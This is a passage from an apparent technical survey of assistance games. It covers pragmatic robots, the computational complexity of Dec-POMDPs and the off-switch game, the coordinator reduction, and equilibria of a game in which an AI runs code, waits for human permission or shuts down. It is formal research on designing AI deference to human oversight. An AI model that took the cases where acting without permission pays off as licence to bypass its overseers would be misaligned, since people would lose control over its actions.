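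| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Human acts as if alone** | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| **Human teaches** | 1.6 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot loses 0.4 when the human isn't teaching, because she sometimes starts the tall shape with a side block and the robot then completes the wide one. It gains 0.4 when she is teaching. On average payoff alone, it is the better choice if more than half of people teach.

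Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the routes from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot identified the safe colours slightly less often than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant. The model of a pedagogic human fitted only 70% of these people better than the model of someone acting alone did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But an accuracy of 90% would still have been higher than the literal robot's, so people must also depart from the pedagogic model in ways the mixture doesn't capture.

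A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can still lead a robot to worse guesses about what they want. Milli and Dragan prove this is possible with an example in which the robot starts by treating two goals as equally likely, although one is twice as common in the data. The less accurate model leads to better guesses only because one of its errors happens to compensate for the robot's wrong prior.

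Malik and colleagues found more encouraging results in a pilot study with 12 people, who cooked on a screen with both kinds of robot. The pragmatic robot was clearly more successful only when there were five possible recipes, but 10 of the 12 preferred it. The participants knew which robot was designed for users who teach it, and most had a technical background. Many said they had behaved similarly with both.

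In simulations, Malik and colleagues also found that the human's behaviour mattered more than the robot's interpretation of it. On average across the robots, pairs with a pedagogic human made the right dish more than 90% of the time. When the human acted as if alone, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was noisy.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control over the result. This doesn't contradict the ranking, which compares average payoffs. In the block game with b = 0.2, the literal robot averages 1.6 with either human only because most people want the tall shape. Those who want the wide one can never get it. With the pragmatic robot, anyone who knows how it behaves can get either shape.

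This control is also valuable if the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot starts with b = 0.2, but people want the wide shape more than a third of the time. The pragmatic robot then earns more on average than the literal robot, even if nobody teaches. If the prior is right and very lopsided, however, the literal robot earns more on average unless nearly everyone teaches. With b = 0.01, about 98% of people would have to teach before the pragmatic robot did better.

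Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, instead of robots that make stronger assumptions about their teachers. The pragmatic robot in the block game is arguably easier to teach and also makes stronger assumptions. Its designers derived its policy from several layers of reasoning about a human who reasons about a robot, but a user only has to notice that the robot always puts its block at the side.

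## How hard it is to find the best joint policy

In the block game, one round of best responses was enough to find a team-optimal pair of policies, because each of the human's moves could stand for a different goal. Most team problems have no such shortcut, so the designer has to search for the best joint policy. This search can be extremely slow, even with only two agents and a complete and correct model of the problem.

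### P, NP and NEXP

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in time at most a fixed power of the length. In NP, every "yes" has a solution that can be checked in polynomial time, though finding it may take much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this. In NEXP, a solution can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP-complete problems, the hardest in that class, provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, because P and NEXP are known to be different.

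To fit these classes, the problem of finding the best joint policy must be restated as a yes-or-no question, usually whether some joint policy has an expected payoff of at least K.

### One round, two agents

Tsitsiklis and Athans begin *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* with a problem that has no payoffs. Two agents each choose an action based only on their own observation. Each pair of observations has a list of acceptable pairs of actions, and the problem is to decide whether some pair of policies always produces an acceptable pair. This would be trivial if both agents saw both observations.

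If there are two agents with two actions each, the problem is in P. Suppose we try action A for one of agent 1's observations. For some of agent 2's observations, this may leave only one acceptable action, and those actions may in turn force some of agent 1's other choices. If the chain ends in a contradiction, we try B instead. If it doesn't, we can keep these choices and move on to an observation that the chain didn't reach. But the problem is NP-complete if one agent has a third action, or if there are three agents with two actions each.

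A designer would usually accept a policy pair that sometimes fails, as long as it does well on average. This makes the problem harder. Tsitsiklis and Athans prove that minimizing the expected cost is NP-hard even with two agents, two actions each, and costs that are always 0 or 1. In that case it's easy to find out whether the team can avoid all cost, but hard to find the lowest expected cost if it can't.

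Their proof is about two sensors that each send one bit to a central processor. The processor chooses between two hypotheses, picking the second only if both bits are 1. Finding the sensor rules that lead to the fewest errors is NP-complete, even when somebody who saw both readings would never make an error. The off-switch game has the same form if the AI can't act alone, since the action then goes ahead only if the AI waits and the human permits it.

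The sensor problem becomes easy if the two readings are independent given the true hypothesis. Each sensor should then send a 1 when its reading favours the second hypothesis strongly enough, so we only have to find the two thresholds. With 20 possible readings per sensor, there are 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of thresholds, instead of about a trillion pairs of rules.

### The off-switch game as a graph problem

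Garber and colleagues prove that the PO-OSG is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can compute a given policy pair's expected payoff by going through each pair of observations once. To show that it is NP-hard, they use MAX-CUT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. The task in MAX-CUT is to split the vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

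Any graph with n vertices can be turned into an off-switch game. Chance draws two vertices independently, with every vertex equally likely. The human sees the first and the AI sees the second. If the action goes ahead, it earns n² when an edge joins the two vertices, −n⁴ when they are the same vertex, and 0 otherwise. Not acting earns 0. (The published proof swaps the two agents' vertices partway through, but the payoffs are symmetric, so the result still holds.)

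Take a path of three vertices, with edges from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. An edge is then worth 9 and a repeated vertex −81:

| | AI sees 1 | AI sees 2 | AI sees 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human sees 1** | −81 | 9 | 0 |
| **Human sees 2** | 9 | −81 | 9 |
| **Human sees 3** | 0 | 9 | −81 |

The AI should never act alone, because it would earn (9 − 81 + 9)/3 = −21 on average after seeing vertex 2 and −24 after seeing vertex 1 or 3. So for each vertex it either waits or shuts down.

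The human should also not permit on any vertex where the AI waits. One such vertex would reduce the expected payoff by 81/9 = 9, while all four edge cells in the table together add only 36/9 = 4. The vertices on which she permits and those on which the AI waits therefore form two groups with no vertex in common. The action goes ahead when her vertex is in her group and the AI's is in its group, so each edge between the groups adds 9/9 = 1 to the expected payoff.

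So the expected payoff is the number of edges between the groups. The best split puts vertex 2 in one group and vertices 1 and 3 in the other. For example, the AI waits only on 2 and the human permits on 1 and 3, which gives an expected payoff of 2. The same argument works for every graph, so a fast algorithm for off-switch games would also solve MAX-CUT fast.

Alternating best responses can stop before reaching the best joint policy in these games. On a path of four vertices, suppose the AI waits on the two end vertices and the human permits on the two middle ones. These policies earn 2, and either agent would lower that by changing its policy alone. But they could earn 3 if the AI waited on vertices 1 and 3 and the human permitted on 2 and 4. Both agents would have to change their policies to exchange vertices 3 and 4.

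NP-completeness is less of an obstacle if the human can observe only a few different things. A computer can then try all her policies and find the AI's best response to each, as in the File Deletion Game, and it hardly matters how many things the AI might observe. If she chooses between two actions, she has 1,024 policies with 10 possible observations, but about 10¹⁸ with 60, which is too many to try.

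A designer can avoid the search by assuming that the human ignores what she could infer from the AI's waiting. Her policy then depends only on her own observation, and both it and the AI's best response take polynomial time to compute. Garber and colleagues think this may also be a more realistic model of people, citing experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead. The assumption doesn't reduce the pair's payoff in the File Deletion Game. On the path of three vertices, however, she would refuse on every vertex, because the action looks bad on average whatever she sees, and the pair would earn 0 instead of 2.

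### Many rounds

When a game has several steps, a policy needs an action for every history of observations an agent might have had. In Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen, and then gets one of two noisy observations. An agent's policy therefore has to specify one action for the first step, two for the second, four for the third and so on, one for each possible history.

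| Steps | Decisions in one agent's policy | Policies for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 5 | 31 | 3³¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10⁴⁸⁸ |

An agent with a actions and o observations has a^((oʰ − 1)/(o − 1)) policies for h steps. This formula follows from the count in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026). For five steps of Dec-Tiger, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ policy pairs, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 12 trillion years to check them all.

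A large number of candidate policies doesn't by itself make the problem hard, since an algorithm might skip most of them. But Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. Their theorem covers Dec-POMDPs with a finite number of steps T that is smaller than the number of states. For any fixed number of agents, two or more, deciding whether some joint policy has an expected total payoff of at least K is NEXP-complete. The limit on T keeps the histories short enough that a joint policy can be written down and checked in exponential time.

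With one agent, the corresponding problem can be solved in polynomial time if the agent sees the state. If the agent sees only part of it, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Known exact algorithms for the partially observed problem take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues expect the decentralized problem to take doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

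### Two witnesses and a very large grid

The proof starts from a puzzle about square tiles. One list contains the pairs of tile types that may be placed side by side, and another contains the pairs that may be placed one above the other. The puzzle is to decide whether an n × n grid can be filled according to both lists, with a given type in the top left corner. It is NEXP-complete because the grid's size is specified only by the number n, written in binary. Thirty binary digits are enough to specify a grid with about 10¹⁸ squares.

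Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. Chance picks two squares of the grid at random and reveals the first to agent 1 and the second to agent 2, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its own square, without knowing the other's square. The team gets 0 if the answers pass all of these checks, and −1 otherwise:

- If the two squares are the same, so are the two tiles.
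- If agent 1's square is the top left corner, agent 1 names the required tile.
- If agent 2's square is immediately to the right of agent 1's, the tiles may stand side by side.
- If agent 2's square is immediately below agent 1's, the tiles may stand one above the other.

The two agents are questioned separately, and neither knows which check will apply, so each needs an answer for every square. The first check forces them to use the same plan for the whole grid, and the others ensure that the plan solves the puzzle. The agents can therefore get an expected payoff of exactly 0 only if the puzzle has a solution.

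The game's description stays short even though the grid is huge. The state records the latest digit, the number of digits so far, and whether the squares could still turn out to be identical, adjacent or in the corner. It leaves out the two positions, which would require exponentially many states. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, chance reveals 40 digits in all and each agent answers once, but each agent's policy has to specify a tile for each of more than a million squares.

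Adding an agent who sees the entire state doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. Bernstein and colleagues add a third agent of this kind who has only one possible action. The three agents' observations together now determine the state, but the problem is just as hard as before because the third agent can't tell the others anything.

### Near-optimal policies and endless games

One might settle for a nearly optimal joint policy. This is easy to find in the tiling game, because two random squares are rarely identical or adjacent. On the 1,024 by 1,024 grid, agents who always name the corner tile fail a check at most about twice in a million games. Approximation can also help with the graphs behind the off-switch game. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a split that cuts, on average, at least 87.8% as many edges as the best split.

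However, near-optimal policies are also hard to find in general. According to "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*" (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024), Rabinovich and colleagues proved in 2003 that it is NEXP-hard to find a joint policy whose expected payoff is within a given distance ε of the best. No polynomial-time method can therefore come that close in every Dec-POMDP, though one may do so in many.

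If the game never ends, the question can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that this is true of whether a single agent in an infinite-horizon POMDP can exceed a given expected payoff. The result also holds for Dec-POMDPs, because a POMDP can be written as a Dec-POMDP in which the other agents have nothing to do. With a discount factor, a designer can still get as close as she likes to the best payoff by ignoring the distant future. If the discount factor is 0.9 and no payoff is larger than 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds up to less than 0.01. But she then has to solve a 66-step problem, and exact solvers can usually handle far fewer steps.

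### Problems with helpful structure

Many problems have structure that makes them easier to solve, including assistance games in which only the human has private information. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) study problems in which each agent's actions and observations concern only its own part of the world, and problems in which the team has to reach a goal. These classes range in complexity from NEXP to P, and Goldman and Zilberstein give polynomial-time algorithms for two useful kinds of goal-reaching problem.

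They also find that letting the agents communicate doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they consider. A class that allows communication can still include problems where the penalty for sending a message outweighs its benefit, and those are as hard as they would be without communication. When the agents share every observation, they are in effect a single agent, and the problem falls from NEXP to PSPACE.

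Karabulut and Braun consider large groups of interchangeable agents, where only the number of agents following each policy matters. If 12 agents each have 8 policies, there are about 69 billion ways to assign policies to agents, but only 50,388 ways to choose how many agents follow each one. If the number of steps and the number of agent types are fixed, the time needed to find the best joint policy grows only polynomially with the number of agents. This doesn't help with one human and one AI, because they aren't interchangeable.

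Rewriting a problem can make it more convenient without making it easier. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) proves that any Dec-POMDP where the agents choose at the same time can be converted into one where they choose in turn, with no loss of payoff. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that some such reductions "merely relabel the difficulty". Still, choosing in turn lets programmers adapt single-agent methods, and current solvers use a similar idea.

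### What current solvers can do

*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) describes RS-MAA* as the state of the art among exact solvers. The program builds joint policies one decision at a time. For each unfinished policy, it computes an upper bound on the value of any way of finishing it, and it always continues with the policy that has the highest bound. It can stop once a finished policy's value is at least as high as every remaining bound, because no other policy can then do better. It also merges histories that leave an agent with the same beliefs about the state and about what the other agent has seen.

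In tests, RS-MAA* solved Dec-Tiger over nine steps in 6 seconds, but ten steps took 271 seconds, about 45 times as long. Ten steps allow about 10⁹⁷⁶ policy pairs, so the program skips nearly all of them. In a larger problem, where two agents push small boxes alone or a big one together, RS-MAA* solved four steps in 18 seconds and ran out of memory at five. When the Dec-Tiger agents shared all their observations, a related program solved ten steps in less than a second, and the expected payoff rose from 15.2 to 60.5.

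Approximate solvers handle much longer games. Koops and colleagues restrict each agent to its last few observations and discard the less promising unfinished policies. They also compute an upper limit on the best payoff by solving a version of the problem in which the agents occasionally learn the true state. For 100 steps of box pushing, they found a joint policy worth 2,433.5 and an upper limit of 2,453.4, so the policy is within 1% of the best. For 100 steps of Dec-Tiger, they found a policy worth 170.9 and an upper limit of 206.4. That policy may fall well short of the best, or the limit may be well above what any policy can achieve.

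*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) presents a polynomial-time method that improves one agent's policy at a time and gives each agent only a few memory states. The method guarantees only a local optimum, so it is consistent with the hardness theorems.

Sinha and colleagues look for better local optima by giving high payoffs extra weight at first, which makes the agents optimistic, and then gradually removing the extra weight. Suppose two agents earn 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ, and each starts by choosing A 90% of the time. On average, A is worth 0.8 to either agent and B is worth −8.4, so ordinary best responses lead both to A. Extra weight on the 6 can make B the better choice. Sinha and colleagues also change the policies only partway at each update, so that the agents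 don't stop exploring too soon. Without these two changes, the method scored −200 in 100 steps of Dec-Tiger, which is what the agents get if they listen at every step instead of opening a door.

The table compares their results over 100 steps with the best results from solvers that use longer histories. In the Mars rovers problem, several vehicles coordinate their visits to research sites.

| | Longer histories | Sinha and colleagues, no memory | Sinha and colleagues, 3 or 4 memory states |
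|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 170.9 | −123.0 | 152.0 |
| Box pushing | 2,433.5 | 2,228.6 | 2,421.3 |
| Mars rovers | 249.9 | 252.6 | 253.9 |

Box pushing and Mars rovers have many more states than Dec-Tiger, yet agents with no memory do well in both. Sinha and colleagues conclude that how much memory the agents need is an important part of a problem's difficulty, and that researchers need harder test problems. Other solvers exploit different kinds of structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025), for example, presents a solver for large problems in which actions have predictable effects.

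Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledged in 1985 that an algorithm's average performance may matter more in practice than its worst case, though average performance is harder to analyze. The solvers' results support this view on these test problems. But the test problems are all small compared with a problem like the Minecraft assistance game, which has too many possible houses for any program to list.

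The theorems about when an AI should wait for a human describe team-optimal pairs of policies, and they hold even if nobody can compute one. In a large game, a designer will usually have to use a pair found by an approximate method. Without a good upper limit on the payoff, she won't know how much better the best pair would be, or whether the AI in that pair would wait in the same situations.

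## Turning an assistance game into a problem for one planner

When the agents share part of their information, a designer can avoid some of this search. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, show how to turn such a team problem into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. They wrote for control engineers, whose sensors and controllers often share some of their data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later used the method to show that the standard assistance game is much easier than a general Dec-POMDP.

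Designers need this method because no agent in a team can plan step by step from its own point of view. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) explains that the payoff an agent should expect from an action depends on the other agents' past and future policies, which the designer hasn't chosen yet.

### The coordinator

We split what the agents know into common information, which they all have, and each agent's private information. We then imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a map from that agent's private information to an action, because the right action may depend on something the coordinator can't see. In the File Deletion Game, one prescription for the AI is "Run the code if it is legacy, wait if it is modern."

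Each agent looks up its own private information in its prescription and acts. Some of what happens, such as an action that everyone sees, then becomes common information. The coordinator uses this information to update a common belief, which is a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and the agents' private information. Then it chooses new prescriptions.

This is a POMDP with one decision-maker:

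- The hidden state is the state of the world plus everyone's private information.
- An action is a set of prescriptions, one for each agent.
- An observation is whatever has just become common.
- The payoff is the team's payoff.

The coordinator can do exactly as well as the team. Under any joint policy, once the common information is fixed, each agent's policy is a map from private information to action, which the coordinator could have prescribed. Conversely, the agents can work out every prescription from the common information and follow it without a coordinator. The actions are the same in both cases, so the expected payoff is too. Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, suggest picturing each agent with an identical copy of the coordinator. The copies receive the same common information, so they always agree.

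A programmer can now work backwards from the last step, as in any POMDP. If b is the common belief and b′ is the updated belief, the best achievable payoff from step t onwards is

V_t(b) = max E[ payoff at step t + V_{t+1}(b′) ],

where the maximum is over all sets of prescriptions. Because the coordinator changes both agents' policies at once, it can't get stuck at a poor equilibrium as alternating best responses can.

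Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in search with two agents who have two actions each. Both agents see one shared yes-or-no fact, and each also sees a private one of its own. Each agent has 16 policies, which makes 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared fact separately. Each value has 16 pairs of prescriptions, so the coordinator compares only 32 pairs in total.

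In the File Deletion Game, the human and the AI share no observations at the start, but they both know if the AI waits. The coordinator therefore chooses a prescription for the AI first and one for the human after a wait. Let q be the common belief, after a wait, that the code is modern. Permitting it is worth 3 − 8q on version 1.0 and 6q − 1 on version 2.0, and refusing is worth 0. The best prescription for the human therefore earns

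V(q) = ½ max(3 − 8q, 0) + ½ max(6q − 1, 0).

| Prescription for the AI | q after a wait | V(q) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait on both types | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| run legacy, wait on modern | 1 | 2.5 | **1.75** |
| shut down on legacy, wait on modern | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| wait on legacy, shut down on modern | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The other five prescriptions earn at most 0.75. The coordinator finds the same team-optimal pair as a search through all 36 policy pairs. The common belief q captures what the human learns when the AI waits.

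### When only the human has private information

In the standard assistance game, the payoff parameter θ is the only private information. The coordinator's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| × |Θ| possible values however long the game lasts. Since s is common information, the common belief only has to cover θ, and it equals the AI's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that some team-optimal pair of policies depends on the history only through the current state and that belief.

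We can see a belief update in the block game, in which the human wants either a wide or a tall shape and adds a block before the robot does. Let b be the common belief that she wants the wide shape. After she adds a block, Bayes' rule gives

b′ = b × P(block | wide) / [ b × P(block | wide) + (1 − b) × P(block | tall) ].

The two probabilities on the right come from her prescription. Suppose b is 0.2 and she adds a block at the side. If the prescription was "side for wide, top for tall", the new belief is 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) = 1. If it was "side for both", the belief stays at 0.2. The table lists all four prescriptions and the robot's best move after each block.

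| Her block if she wants wide / tall | b′ after a side block | b′ after a top block | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| side / side | 0.2 | – | 1.6 |
| side / top | 1 | 0 | **2** |
| top / side | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| top / top | – | 0.2 | 1.6 |

A prescription specifies what the human does for every possible θ, so the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses one of |A_H|^|Θ| prescriptions for the human and one of |A_A| actions for the AI. With 4 human actions, 10 possible parameters and 4 AI actions, that makes 4¹⁰ × 4 = 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million options per step, even though the hidden state has only 10 values for each state of the world.

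### A shortcut for the human's half

Malik and colleagues avoided listing the human's prescriptions by working with plans for the AI. A plan σ consists of the AI's next action a_A and a rule v that maps each action the human might take to the plan the AI follows next.

Suppose we fix a plan σ. If the parameter is θ and the human takes action a_H in state s, the pair can expect

Q_σ(s, θ, a_H) = R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) α_{v(a_H)}(s′, θ),

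where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and α is the value of the plan that the AI will follow from there. A prescription δ for the human then earns Σ b(θ) Q_σ(s, θ, δ(θ)), with one term for each θ. Each term depends only on her action for that one θ, so we can choose the best action for each θ separately:

α_σ(s, θ) = max Q_σ(s, θ, a_H), with the maximum over her actions a_H.

This is Malik and colleagues' modified Bellman update. A Bellman update computes the value of acting now from the values of acting later. With 4 actions and 10 parameters, the modified version compares 40 numbers instead of about a million prescriptions and still finds a team-optimal pair.

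The planner can treat each value of θ separately, even though what the human does for one value affects what the AI can infer about the others. This works because a plan already fixes how the AI responds to each of her actions, whatever it infers from them. The belief matters only when the planner compares plans. In the block game, the robot has four plans. If it always adds its block at the side, she can earn 2 with either goal. Each of the other three plans earns at most 0 with one of the goals, so always adding the block at the side is best for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

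The update also works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as we can use the Q values to calculate how likely she is to take each action. We then replace the maximum with an average over her actions.

Malik and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on their kitchen game. With two ingredients, they compared the time needed to find the best pair of policies:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
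|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the standard update ran for two hours without finishing, while the modified one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also added their update to POMCP, an approximate solver that samples possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, the modified solver made the right dish 63% of the time after 30,000 samples, compared with 43% for the original. The largest games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

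Later researchers have mostly moved away from computing the best pair exactly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider planning over beliefs too slow for a robot to do while it is working, even with the modified update, so they look for games that one round of best responses can solve. For their Minecraft assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a model of the human on recorded play and then looked for the AI's best response to that model. Finding this response is a POMDP for the AI alone, with no prescriptions for the human. PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, failed on it, so they used a tree search guided by a neural network's predictions. Their approach can handle far more goals than Malik and colleagues' solver, but it doesn't look for a team-optimal pair.

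*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the human acts once, the AI responds once, and only the human knows θ. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best policy pair's payoff, even if one planner chooses both policies. (The proof assumes that fast randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, which most experts believe.) The modified update doesn't avoid this limit, because the AI has a separate plan for each way of assigning responses to the human's possible actions. With 4 AI actions and 30 human actions, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, plans for a single round.

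Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also show that a fast algorithm can reach 63%. Each response the AI commits to gives the human one more option, such as "make one of each item and get 50 more of both". She picks the option that is best for her θ, so a new option helps less when she already has many. Fast algorithms with a 63% guarantee exist for problems with this kind of diminishing return.

### When the AI has private information too

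If the AI also has private observations, the coordinator's hidden state has to include them, and in general the AI's whole private history. Suppose the AI gets one of two private readings in each round. After 10 rounds there are 1,024 possible histories, and a prescription has to give the AI an action for each of them. With 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰²⁴ possible prescriptions, or about 10⁶¹⁶, compared with 4 in the standard assistance game.

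Malik and colleagues' shortcut no longer applies, because it works only if the human knows the whole hidden state. A human who can't see the AI's readings has to average over them, and the right weights depend on what the coordinator has told the AI to do so far.

If the agents share nothing, the coordinator receives no observations and plans everything in advance. Garrido-Merchán points out that the huge number of prescriptions is then unavoidable, because general Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete and reformulating the problem cannot remove that difficulty. Even for a single step, three agents that each have eight possible private observations and four actions have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of prescriptions between them.

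Sharing everything after a short delay keeps the private histories short, but finding a team-optimal pair is still hard. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) proves that it is NP-hard even when two agents share all their observations just one step late. In a one-step game, the shared information arrives too late to use, so the agents face the problem that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved hard in 1985.

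In small games the coordinator is still useful. Sokota and colleagues compared learning methods on six tiny card games. A simple learning algorithm found the best joint policy in all six when it acted as the coordinator. Five algorithms that train the agents without a coordinator each solved at most four. For larger games, Sokota and colleagues used a neural network to suggest promising prescriptions, so the program doesn't have to consider them all. This method found the best joint policy more than half the time in two games with up to tens of thousands of states.

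Khan and Subramanian (2023) note in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* that when a rule limits how often the AI may do something, the best policies may have to be random, so the coordinator has infinitely many prescriptions to choose from. Suppose the AI in the File Deletion Game may run code without permission in at most a quarter of all cases. Half of all code is legacy code, so a deterministic AI can never run legacy code without asking, and the pair earns at most 1.25. If the AI instead tosses a coin, running legacy code without asking on heads and shutting down on tails, it obeys the limit and the pair earns 1.5.

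### When one agent sees everything the other sees

In some games between the standard assistance game and the general case, both agents are unsure about the state of the world, but one sees everything the other sees and does. Xie, Dibangoye and Buffet (2020), in *Optimally Solving Two-Agent Decentralized POMDPs Under One-Sided Information Sharing*, prove that the better-informed agent in such a game needs only its belief about the state, while the other agent needs a probability for each belief its partner might hold.

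In an assistance game, the better-informed agent could be a human who sees all of the AI's sensor readings but doesn't know exactly what an action will do. If the agents' combined observations reveal the state, she is certain of it, so the AI's belief about her belief is just a belief about the state, as in the standard assistance game. Xie and colleagues also extend Malik and colleagues' update to the new case, and the time to compute each update grows only polynomially.

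In a ten-step test on Dec-Tiger, the game with a tiger behind one of two doors, the best expected payoff with one-sided sharing is 37.5, compared with 15.2 when the agents share nothing and 60.5 when they share all their observations. The fastest version of the program found the optimum in 2.3 seconds.

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to chains of agents in which each agent knows everything the one below it knows. One example is a line of self-driving vehicles in which each vehicle passes all its data to the one behind. The planner can choose the agents' actions one agent at a time, starting at the bottom of the chain, without losing any payoff.

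In the File Deletion Game, each player knows something the other doesn't, so the information isn't one-sided. If the human saw everything the AI sees, the AI could always wait, by Garber and colleagues' theorem. Off-switch games with that kind of one-sided information therefore leave out the cases in which a team-optimal AI has to act without asking.

### Both parties have to follow their prescriptions

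The coordinator's solution assumes that each agent follows its prescription and knows the other's. The common belief is correct only if both assumptions hold, which is why the pragmatic robot in the block game does worse with a human who isn't teaching.

If several joint policies are equally good, the agents' copies of the coordinator must also choose the same one. An engineer can ensure this for two robots by giving them the same program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to program the human as well, though they think the solution could help train people to be better teachers.

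Ananthakrishnan and colleagues remove part of this requirement when a human and an AI play the one-round game many times and θ may change between rounds. After each round, the human calculates a good policy pair from the values of θ so far and plays her half of it. The AI doesn't need to be told the pair, because any learning algorithm that adapts well to a changing partner can work out the other half from her actions and the payoffs. She changes policies only rarely, which gives the AI time to adapt.

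Over many rounds, the human and the AI's average payoff approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. To halve the shortfall from that level, they need about 16 times as many rounds, or about 4 times as many if they agree beforehand on a code that lets the human use sequences of actions to tell the AI which policy to follow. The human still has to do the planner's calculation and play her half of the result.

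## Why separately trained agents can settle on a worse joint policy

The coordinator's solution needs somebody to plan both policies at once. Engineers more often let the agents learn, and each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy to the other's current one. When the agents share a payoff, this process usually converges, but it may converge to a pair of policies much worse than the team-optimal pair. The File Deletion Game is small enough that we can find every pair on which the agents can get stuck.

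### The worse equilibria of the File Deletion Game

In Garber and colleagues' team-optimal policy pair, worth 1.75, the AI runs legacy code but waits when the code is modern, and the human gives permission only on version 2.0. Checking all 36 pairs reveals six more equilibria, two worth 0.75 and four worth 0.5.

In one equilibrium worth 0.75, the AI waits on legacy code and shuts itself down on modern code, and the human permits only on version 1.0. Because the AI asks only when the code is legacy, permitting is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, so the human does best to permit on the first and refuse on the second. The AI can't do better by changing only its own policy either. On legacy code, waiting earns 1.5 on average, running the code earns 1 and shutting down earns 0. On modern code, waiting would earn −2.5, because she would permit the code exactly when it crashes her computer.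 Running modern code without asking earns 0, the same as shutting down, which is why there is a second equilibrium with the same payoff.

In one equilibrium worth 0.5, the AI runs legacy code, shuts down on modern code and never asks, and the human would always permit if asked. Because the AI never asks, the human's policy doesn't affect the payoff. The AI gains nothing by asking, because when the human always permits, asking earns the same as running the code: 1 on legacy and 0 on modern. In the other three equilibria worth 0.5, the AI also always runs legacy code and never asks. They differ from the first in what the AI does with modern code, or in that the human would refuse every request.

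The agents can leave the 0.5 equilibria without any loss. The human can switch to permitting only on version 2.0, which changes nothing at first, and the AI's best response then leads to 1.75. The 0.75 equilibrium is harder to leave, as the payoffs of the old and new policies show:

| | Human permits on 1.0 only | Human permits on 2.0 only |
|---|---|---|
| **AI waits on legacy, shuts down on modern** | 0.75 | −0.25 |
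| **AI runs legacy, waits on modern** | −0.75 | 1.75 |

If either the human or the AI switches policy alone, the team does worse. Occasional accidental switches don't help much, because the human keeps the same answers unless the AI waits on modern code more than 20% of the time, and the AI keeps waiting on legacy code unless the human gives the wrong answer more than 25% of the time.

If the agents take turns to adopt best responses, the result depends on where they start:

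| Starting policy | The other agent's best response | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|
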